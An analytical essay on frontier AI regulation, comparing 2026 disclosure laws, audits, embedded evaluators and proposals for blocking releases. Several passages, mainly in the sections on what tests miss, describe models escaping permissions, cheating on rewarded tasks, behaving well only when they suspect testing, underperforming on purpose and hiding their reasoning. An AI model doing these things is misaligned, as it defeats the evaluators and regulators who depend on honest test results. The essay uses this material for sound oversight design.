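Most of the information the public gets under the state laws comes when a company releases a model. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would add a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models a company offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. For each of the four catastrophic risks, the company would have to report what the models can do, which threats it is tracking and how much risk remains after safeguards. These reports would reveal dangers that build up between releases, for example if a company gave its internal research agents more and more access over several months. The public would learn little about this under the state laws, because companies send their summaries of internal risk to the government in confidence.

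Anthropic also sets a useful standard for redactions. A reader of the public report should reach a similar view of the overall risk to someone with all the company's information. Under this standard, a company could redact the details of a pathogen test, but not the fact that the model passed it. The state laws require only that each redaction be necessary.

The annual certification of compliance would change what officials need to prove. Today a company that ignores its framework breaks the law, but somebody has to find out and prove it. With certification, staff would have to check compliance before the company signs, and a materially false certificate would itself be a violation. The safety framework would have to name the corporate officer accountable for it. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue, so they could hurt a large company, which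 $1 million does not.

In other respects the proposal would require less than the states do. Its deadline for incident reports is 15 days, the same as California's but longer than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The states require a report for every new or substantially modified frontier model, while the proposal would require a new system card only when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors in a risk category or has materially weaker safeguards.

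### The first year of SB 53

There is little public evidence of how SB 53 has worked. Developers and members of the public file incident reports through a confidential portal, which the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Those reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first official summary, which will be anonymized and aggregated, is not due until January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether developers have reported many incidents or none. There also appears to be no public record of a penalty under the law.

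*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, is the most substantial study so far. It is mainly a guide to implementing SB 53, so it can't settle whether the law has made anyone safer. It was written by people close to the subject, some of whom have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or Cal OES. It finds that previously hypothetical risks were documented in the year after the law passed, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. It recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Basic questions are still open, including how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

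Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, which is generous. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text supports this objection, since companies must keep unredacted documents for five years but nothing in SB 53 gives an agency a routine right to inspect them. Illinois will partly fill the gap with its annual audits. California's November recommendations go further and would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, which amounts to admitting that "trust but verify" has relied more on trust than on verification.

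The law has had more influence on other legislatures. New York and Illinois adopted its structure and most of its text, including its definition of an incident.

### Evidence first, rules later

The case for disclosure starts from what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If governments regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. Disclosure lets governments learn in the meantime. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* likewise praises SB 53 for leaving room to build rules around demonstrated risks. A detailed testing rule written in 2023, for instance, would probably have focused on chatbots giving dangerous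 answers and done little about agents that break into other companies' servers.

Amodei, who backed disclosure laws in 2025, still accepts this logic. Transparency was meant to supply evidence for precisely targeted legislation, and in June 2026 he called for that legislation. He wants outside testing and a government power to block or reverse releases, modeled on aviation, and he would keep incident reporting. He therefore disagrees with the defenders of disclosure largely about timing. His case for acting now is strong on cyber risk, because we already know that frontier models can find and exploit serious software flaws.

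It is weaker for biological weapons, where Amodei says only that the risks "may soon follow". But waiting for incidents would be a bad way to learn about that risk, since the first report might come after an attack. Test results are much better evidence, because a developer can find out that a model helps a novice make a pathogen before anyone makes one. The current laws are least demanding on testing. They require a summary of whatever assessments the company's own framework calls for, and they let the company choose the tests.

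The events of 2026 also give reason to doubt that these laws, as written, will supply the evidence. The public learned about the Hugging Face break-in and the police tip even though SB 53 did not require companies to report either. Companies, to their credit, disclosed much of this themselves, but a government can't plan around information that companies are free to withhold. Lawmakers who want evidence first should therefore be among the most eager to widen the definition of an incident.

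## Outside testing and audits

The disclosure laws in California and New York let a developer test its models without an outside evaluator. Most of the 2026 proposals would involve someone from outside the company, but they differ on who that should be and who should pay. People also use "audit" for several kinds of checks that are meant to answer different questions.

### Tests, reviews and audits

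A test measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, biologists might ask the model to guide a novice through making a pathogen and then score its instructions. The evaluator needs access to the model, preferably with its safeguards off, and to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The scores usually go to the developer, which summarizes them in the system card, and to CAISI if CAISI ran the test.

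In a review of the risk assessment, an evaluator examines the developer's argument. If a company reports that its model did fairly well on the pathogen test but that filters block most dangerous requests, and concludes that the remaining risk is low, the evaluator checks whether those findings support the conclusion. Under Anthropic's June proposal, the evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions, and state whether it disagreed with any key claim.

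An audit checks whether a company did what its safety framework and the law require. The auditor reads internal records and interviews staff. If the company promised in its framework to have filters in place before release, the auditor looks for evidence that they were running on release day. A clean audit doesn't show that a model is safe, since a company that promised little can easily comply.

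| | Test of the model | Review of the risk assessment | Audit of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | Does the evidence support the company's view of the risk? | Did the company follow its safety framework and the law? |
| What the outsider needs | The model, ideally with safeguards off | Unredacted reports, the models, answers from staff | Internal records, systems, staff interviews |
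| What comes out | Scores and transcripts | A critique of the company's reasoning | A list of violations, or a finding that there were none |
| Main readers | The developer and CAISI | The public and regulators | Regulators and the company, sometimes the public |

A review of a developer's risk report can find faults that model testing and compliance audits would miss. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found the evidence in the report inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary of the survey had counted a missing response as a negative answer. Testing the model would not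 have exposed the miscounted response, and a compliance auditor would have had little reason to look for it.

In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which uses "audit" broadly, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to standardize what an audit can and cannot conclude. It recommends the lowest level for frontier AI generally and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

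### Testing by CAISI

CAISI already tests models before release under its voluntary agreements with developers. A government tester can draw on classified intelligence and secure computers that private evaluators lack. In biology, for instance, officials may know which step has delayed real weapons programmes, and can test whether a model helps with that step.

OpenAI wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models, once CAISI has the staff for it. CAISI would assess the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

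That last provision protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but it also means that Congress could make the testing duty ineffective by underfunding CAISI, without changing the statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to developers and evaluators. In a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan criticizes OpenAI for specifying preemption of state law in much more detail than the measurement methods and assessor institutions that the rest of its proposal depends on.

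OpenAI also proposes that CAISI certify private assessors to examine the largest developers periodically between releases. The assessors would begin with progress towards recursive self-improvement, models in heavy internal use, and security. They would report their findings to CAISI, and a separate third party would audit compliance each year.

### Illinois's auditors and licensed verifiers

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reporting to independent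 verification; however, companies still write the safety frameworks that the auditors check.

The Great American AI Act would address this weakness by creating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that CAISI would license and large developers would have to hire. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that IVOs would verify compliance and assess adequacy. In the example above, an IVO would check whether the filters were running and whether filters were enough. It would do this every six months, with full access to records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

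The public would learn less from these checks than from the published reviews that Anthropic proposes. IVOs would report to CAISI, which would publish only aggregate findings, with redactions. The draft also bars governments from regulating an activity by using information that AI companies give CAISI about it, yet CAISI is supposed to refer violations to the Attorney General. The draft would need to reconcile these clauses.

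The FRONTIER Act, the successor to the draft, went to committee on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill text separates the two jobs:

- Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an annual compliance audit. Any competent third party could do it if neither side had a financial interest in the other, though the developer could still pay for the work.
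- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

"Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is very hard to judge. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. A model that speeds up drug discovery might save more lives than that and so meet the standard, although many people would reject the tradeoff. No one can yet measure such a risk well enough to tell one in 10,000 from one in 1,000.

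To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan with its benchmarks, its methods and its procedure for prescribing fixes. The Commerce Department would revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if models that the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer had failed to act. This rule gives a verifier a reason to be strict with a paying client, but also a reason to recommend every fix it can think of, which could make the important ones easy to miss.

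Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the June draft, argues that private IVOs should do this work because adequate tests don't exist yet for the government to run, and someone has to develop them quickly. Competing verifiers might do that faster than one agency, but they might also compete to be lenient. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* points out that the June draft would give them a liability shield, which would make leniency less risky for them. Some in the industry worry instead that the draft is too strict and call its auditing regime "aggressive", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

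### Evaluators inside the laboratories

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company, with ongoing access like an employee's. This would let them see more than what a company prepares for a twice-yearly visit. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. His November outline included embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation.

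In *Send Them In*, Leicht argues for the same arrangement because many of the worst risks come from decisions inside the organization, such as how to set up a training run. For example, a team might reward a model for finishing tasks without checking how it finishes them, and the model might learn to cheat. An evaluator who reads the team's messages could object the same week, while one who tests the finished model might never find out why it cheats.

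Anthropic has started to do this voluntarily. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it gave a team from METR employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require redactions (EconoTimes, 2026) but cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

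METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best example so far of what high access produces. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equal to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions, so readers know they are taking the conclusion largely on trust.

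Some secrecy is reasonable. An evaluator with access to every laboratory would be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues give the same warning about a future standards body, and Anthropic's proposal would require evaluators to protect any information they can see. A government official with a security clearance could read the redacted evidence and confirm that it supports the published conclusion, but none of the current voluntary arrangements guarantees that anyone will do so.

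### When the developer pays

A developer that hires its own evaluator can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". Nguyen and colleagues say the closest precedent is the credit-rating industry before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and an agency that gave low ratings could lose the business to a rival. Many top-rated securities then collapsed.

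The problem may be worse in frontier AI because there are so few clients. An evaluator that offends one of about five frontier developers could lose a fifth of its market, while a rating agency that offended one bank still had many other clients.

Anthropic suggests several remedies, and they solve different parts of the problem:

- Pooled funding. Developers pay into a common fund, or the government pays, so no evaluator depends on one client. If all the money comes from developers, evaluators still depend on the industry.
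- Evaluator ratings. A government agency rates evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. This gives evaluators a reputation to protect with someone other than their clients.
- Random assignment. The agency assigns highly rated evaluators to developers by lot, particularly in high-stakes cases. A company can't shop for an evaluator it doesn't choose.
- Cooling-off periods. Evaluators must wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed, so they have less reason to please a future employer.

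Random assignment would most directly stop companies from shopping for evaluators, but it requires several qualified evaluators. Cooling-off periods could make those harder to find, since scarce specialists would have to give up the best-paid jobs in their field for a while. Nguyen and colleagues propose that no AI company pay for the process that defines "safe" and "tested", and that industry funds instead go to shared testing tools that every evaluator could use.

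Outside testers can have ties to AI companies other than funding. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free AI access from the companies it studies. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that similar ties would disqualify an accountant from an audit and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

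The accusation of dependence is hard to reconcile with METR's public statements that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic had redacted most of the key data. The point about authority is stronger. When a company can withdraw an evaluator's access at will, the evaluator has to consider how its next report will affect that access, however honest its staff are, and only a law can fix that.

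Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because it earns money by helping businesses deploy AI and so benefits when customers trust frontier models. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. By comparison, METR estimated in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

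### What tests can miss

Even a fully independent evaluator is limited to the tests that exist, and these are better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. If a model guides a novice through making a pathogen, the evaluator has shown that it can, but if it fails, it may be incapable, or the evaluator may have asked the wrong questions or run out of time.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual way around this. Evaluators test for simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. If a model has them, the developer stops until it has taken sufficient precautions. The method depends on a long enough gap between the simpler ability and the dangerous one, and faster progress shortens that gap. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, a warning that used to come a year ahead now comes about six months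 ahead.

Another problem is that models sometimes suspect they are being tested. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR raised the concern that this could weaken alignment assessments, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. An alignment assessment tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by giving it a chance to disable its own monitoring.

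A model that suspects it is being tested may still act as it otherwise would. If it also suspects a test during almost all ordinary work, its good behaviour may carry over to real use. But a model that suspects a test only when there is one could behave well for evaluators and differently for everyone else, and the evaluators' results would look the same in both cases. This possibility weakens tests of behaviour more than tests of ability, since a model that recognises a pathogen test would still have to underperform deliberately to mislead evaluators.

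Rare behaviour is hard to catch even in a model that suspects nothing. If an evaluator runs a test many times and sees no failures, statisticians can put a rough upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs

After 3,000 clean runs, the model could still fail once in every 1,000 tasks. At that rate, a model that handles a million such tasks a day might fail 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, which is doubtful if the model recognises tests.

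Benchmarks saturate, and Nguyen and colleagues add that their results carry unreported uncertainty. METR did report the uncertainty in its estimate of Anthropic's progress, which used a combined index of benchmark scores. Its main estimate was that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other defensible analyses gave anything from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. If a law set a threshold at twice the earlier speed, whether Anthropic had crossed it would depend on which analysis the regulator preferred.

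Evaluators are also short of time and people. Hassabis's plan and the June executive order both allow up to 30 days of access before release. METR's assessment of one question at one company took about 28 person-weeks, so finishing it in 30 days would have taken six or seven people working full time, and METR lists only 27 technical staff. Nguyen and colleagues think that people who can test frontier models validly are the scarcest resource, and that the private sector increasingly employs them. Illinois has given developers until 2028 to find auditors, but nobody has shown that enough qualified ones will exist by then.

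### What records and repeated checks recover

The best reply to these objections is that evaluators can use evidence besides tests. They can read logs of what a model did in ordinary work, when there were fewer signs of a test, and ask staff about incidents that never appeared in a report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. An evaluator who can read a model's reasoning may at least find that it treated the task as a possible test, and can then discount the result.

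Access to documents has already changed what the public knows. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it called a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording fell somewhat short of Anthropic's own June standard for redactions.

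METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had judged the risk very low when it reviewed the equivalent section of the February report, which covered models from six months earlier. An annual audit could easily have missed this change, which is a good argument for auditing at least twice a year.

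Logs and interviews have limits too. A model can hide its reasoning, staff can forget, and a company that wants to mislead an evaluator can withhold the most revealing files. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public internal evidence, only some of which METR had seen through other work. Anthropic's June proposal would sensibly make it a violation in itself if an evaluator did not get enough time or access to do the job properly, so the government could act without first proving that the model was dangerous.

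## Who may stop a release, and what kind of body decides

In the United States, the developer nearly always decides whether to release a model, even if an evaluator finds it dangerous. None of the three state laws lets an official block a release because the model did badly on a safety test, and the June executive order set up only a voluntary review.

The 2026 proposals differ more on who may stop a release than on testing. OpenAI would leave the decision to the developer. Anthropic would let a government agency block a model or remove it from the market, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can with an aircraft. Hassabis would eventually give the decision to a standards body that the industry funds and the federal government oversees.

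### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's plan would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory, but CAISI would only make recommendations, since its job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision, even if the result was bad or CAISI missed its deadline. An updated model would need a new evaluation only if it crossed a threshold fixed in advance.

OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". CAISI's leadership turnover is another reason to hesitate before giving it a veto. *A FINRA for AI?*, a Fortune newsletter (Kahn, 2026), reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because that person once worked for Anthropic. If an agency with such unstable leadership could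 block releases, a harmless model might wait months for review.

Still, the design is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's principle that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", because one lab would make each release decision, even after the government's evaluator had advised against release.

A developer that ignored CAISI's advice would face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits. OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability, so victims of an attack could sue, and a published warning that the company disregarded would be strong evidence. In a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan identifies liability as what would give the other duties consequences, but notes that OpenAI states it only as a principle. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. As written, that rule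 requires only that an evaluation take place, so a model that performed very badly would still satisfy it.

Khan's main objection is that the evaluation requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI can carry out the evaluations. Suppose five developers each release a major model every two months, and each evaluation takes one team 30 days. CAISI would have 30 evaluations a year, or 900 team-days of work, and would need three teams working almost without a break. Two teams could finish about 24, so six models a year would be released unexamined. These might well be the most complicated ones, since those take longest to evaluate.

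In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* again called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and promised separate proposals on the pace of development.

### Anthropic's agency with power to block

Khan describes Anthropic's June proposal as FAA-style because the government could block or reverse a deployment. The FAA must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and it can ground a design already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes.

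Anthropic's proposal is more tentative than the comparison suggests. Anthropic writes that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models, but acknowledges much room for debate about how. It offers legislators several options, and they could start with a light version and strengthen it later.

In the fullest version, a government agency reads the developer's system cards and risk reports along with the independent evaluator's review. It can act if it finds any of four violations:

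- The developer has not completed and published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator had a conflict of interest or was not qualified.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards working.

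The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases it could seek an order restricting a model that people are already using.

Most of these violations are procedural, so they are fairly easy to prove. Under this design, a judge would have to establish facts such as whether an evaluator got access to the model, and wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a pandemic.

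Anthropic adds several optional limits on the agency. One would require it to sue for every remedy instead of imposing remedies itself. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, it could act at once, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would require one of the four violations before the agency could act, so its own view of the risk would not be enough. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer could challenge any remedy in an expedited court review.

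Limiting the agency's discretion can prevent it from acting on a danger it knows about. If intelligence officers learned that a terrorist group had found a way to use a model in its weapons work, but neither the developer nor the evaluator had reported a significant risk, the agency could not act against the model. It could pass the intelligence to the evaluator and hope for a quick revision. The fourth violation also gives developers a reason to avoid calling the risk from their own models "significant", since that invites a ban and "moderate" might not. Anthropic doesn't define "significant".

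### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis would start with voluntary review of Frontier-class models, up to 30 days before release. The reviewing body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests, such as those for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would check whether AI agents try to get around guardrails or deceive people. Once the review protocol had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass it before its developer could deploy the model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

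The essay attracted unusually wide support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point, according to Kahn. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, which the essay lacks. Hassabis gives no date for the change and doesn't say who would judge whether the protocol works. If the labs helped make that judgment, they could put off the mandatory stage for years by finding faults in the tests.

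Google's corporate position is milder than that of the head of its AI laboratory. Google's June paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. It models FARO on bodies including FINRA, state bar associations and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the power grid. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, writes that FARO could set safety standards and verify voluntary independent audits. Pielemeier and colleagues report that developers would certify themselves to FARO before releasing a significantly more capable model, and that Google presents this as certification instead of a discretionary government power to block releases. Microsoft, at the other end of the range, proposed in 2023 that a new regulator license both the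 deployment of powerful models and the data centres that train them.

### One failed test under three designs

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 October. Tests show that the model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Filters block most such requests, but evaluators get past them in one attempt out of twenty and conclude that the remaining risk is significant. The developer thinks the evaluators are exaggerating the risk and wants to go ahead.

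Under OpenAI's design, CAISI recommends stronger filters. The developer publishes the finding with a rebuttal and releases the model on 1 October as planned.

Under Anthropic's design, the evaluator publishes a review that disagrees with the developer's risk report. That finding is a violation, so the agency can go to court for a fine or a ban, and the developer can end the dispute by fixing the filters. But the violation concerns models "as deployed", and the proposal does not tie each independent evaluation to a release. A developer's lawyers could argue that there is no violation until a model is on sale. If legislators want the agency to act before 1 October, they should say so explicitly in the law, because a ban that begins a month after release may come too late.

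In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer can still release a model after the standards body tells it that the model failed. The public may learn less than under OpenAI's design, since Hassabis only encourages labs to publish technical details. In the mandatory stage, the model can't go on the American market until it passes, though the developer could still sell it in other countries.

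| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis, voluntary stage | Hassabis, mandatory stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the model? | CAISI | An independent evaluator, with an agency acting on the findings | The standards body | The standards body |
| Can the developer release it after a bad result? | Yes, if it publishes the findings and its response | It risks a fine, a ban or an order restricting the model | Yes | Not in the United States |
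| What if a required evaluation is unfinished? | The developer may release once the deadline passes | The missing evaluation is itself a violation | The developer may release | The model has not passed, so it stays off the US market |
| What if the developer disputes the result? | It goes ahead | It can get expedited court review | It goes ahead | Hassabis describes no appeal |

Unfinished evaluations may matter more in practice than failed ones. Evaluators are scarce and models arrive quickly, so missed deadlines will probably be common. Under OpenAI's design, the public gets an unexamined model when a deadline is missed. Anthropic's design puts the burden on the developer, which is unfair if the evaluator was simply slow. A better rule might allow one short extension, during which the developer could release the model to a limited group of customers.

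### How FINRA works

An American brokerage firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join FINRA and pay fees. FINRA writes rules for its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has to approve most of those rules. FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a broker who has cheated customers, and the broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

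The arrangement appeals to people who want oversight without a new government department. Industry fees can pay for salaries that a public agency can't match. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar and generally an opponent of technology regulation, saw merit in Hassabis's idea and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI, according to Kahn.

The mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan would be closer to the approval of drugs or aircraft than to FINRA's work, because a body would test each new model for weeks and decide whether anyone may sell it. FINRA mainly polices how firms behave and doesn't test each new financial product this way. It also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without losing much of its fee income, while a body that depends on about five labs would lose a much larger share.

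Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe five problems that a FINRA for AI would have to solve. They treat these as design requirements, not reasons to delay.

Independence is the issue FINRA knows best. Its rules require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside it. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the outside governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. FINRA's record, as Kahn reports it, gives some support to that worry. A former head of enforcement has called its fines too low, and some big brokerages reportedly find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none in the first year, although a consulting firm, SLCG, counted at least 13 that deserved it.

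Testing a frontier model raises a national security problem that inspecting a brokerage does not, because the examiner may produce something a foreign army could use, such as a working attack on a power grid. Nguyen and colleagues fear that if the standards body handed all such findings to the intelligence agencies, it would become an extension of them, without their protections. If it kept its distance from the agencies, dangerous capabilities might go unexamined until an adversary used them.

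Legitimacy is also harder for an AI body, because its decisions would affect people who have no say in it. Allied governments may not accept standards from an American organization that American companies fund. Within the United States, a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear would not address people's worries about jobs or privacy. Legitimacy seems the least serious of the five problems when the decision is about one model, since a test for pathogen risks doesn't have to address unemployment. It would matter much more if the body became the only AI regulator.

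FINRA can demand a firm's records and punish a refusal. AI evaluators currently get access at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, so the comparison with FINRA would hold only if they had a legal right of access.

The most fundamental difference may be measurement. A regulator can calculate whether a broker holds enough capital to cover its obligations, but nobody has an equivalent figure for a model. A pass also certifies only the system that the examiners saw. If the developer later connects the model to a laboratory's ordering system, the risk may change even though the weights haven't. The separate funding that Nguyen and colleagues propose would help with independence but not with measurement.

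### The Treasury-backed plan

According to Bloomberg's July report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the FINRA-like plan, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The new body would report to the SEC. Kahn says the SEC was chosen because it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to self-regulatory organizations, but Kahn overlooks the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the electricity standards body on Google's list. An energy or technology regulator could oversee the new body if Congress gave it the authority. According to Lawfare, Hassabis told Axios that the AI standards body should be operating before the end of the year.

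It will almost certainly miss that date. By early December the administration had not announced such a body, and there is no public sign that the proposal got past review. Instead, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models in August and did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, from September. The White House Accord, under which companies hire their own auditors, followed later that month. The administration may still return to the FINRA plan, but so far it has chosen arrangements that need neither a new institution nor a power to refuse a release.

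### Hazard levels from nuclear and biosafety rules

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned plan from November, chooses the controls for a model according to the danger it poses. It follows the government's approach to nuclear material and germs. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories according to how far the harm from an accident could spread. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describe four biosafety levels, from ordinary laboratory practice for harmless microbes to sealed suits and filtered air for viruses such as Ebola.

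For AI, the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together write a scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would check it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Each level would require its own safeguards. A model that can summarize biology textbooks might need nothing special, while the imaginary model above might need stronger filters, identity checks on its users, and very tight security for its weights.

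Under the plan, teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as federal inspectors do at nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and would check safeguards during development. The examiners would be government employees, unlike the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed, so a company could not withdraw their access. They would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

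The plan's strictest rules cover AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and models would undergo independent testing before deployment. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly disregarded warnings could face civil liability and penalties. According to the plan, legal protections written for makers of conventional military equipment may currently shield AI companies when their models fail.

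The plan doesn't explicitly give anyone the power to block a commercial release. If the examiners found that a model's filters fell short of its hazard level, the company would presumably be breaking a rule, but the plan doesn't specify whether it would have to keep the model off the market until the matter was resolved. This omission is strange, since a laboratory can't open a high-containment facility while its air filters are still in dispute.

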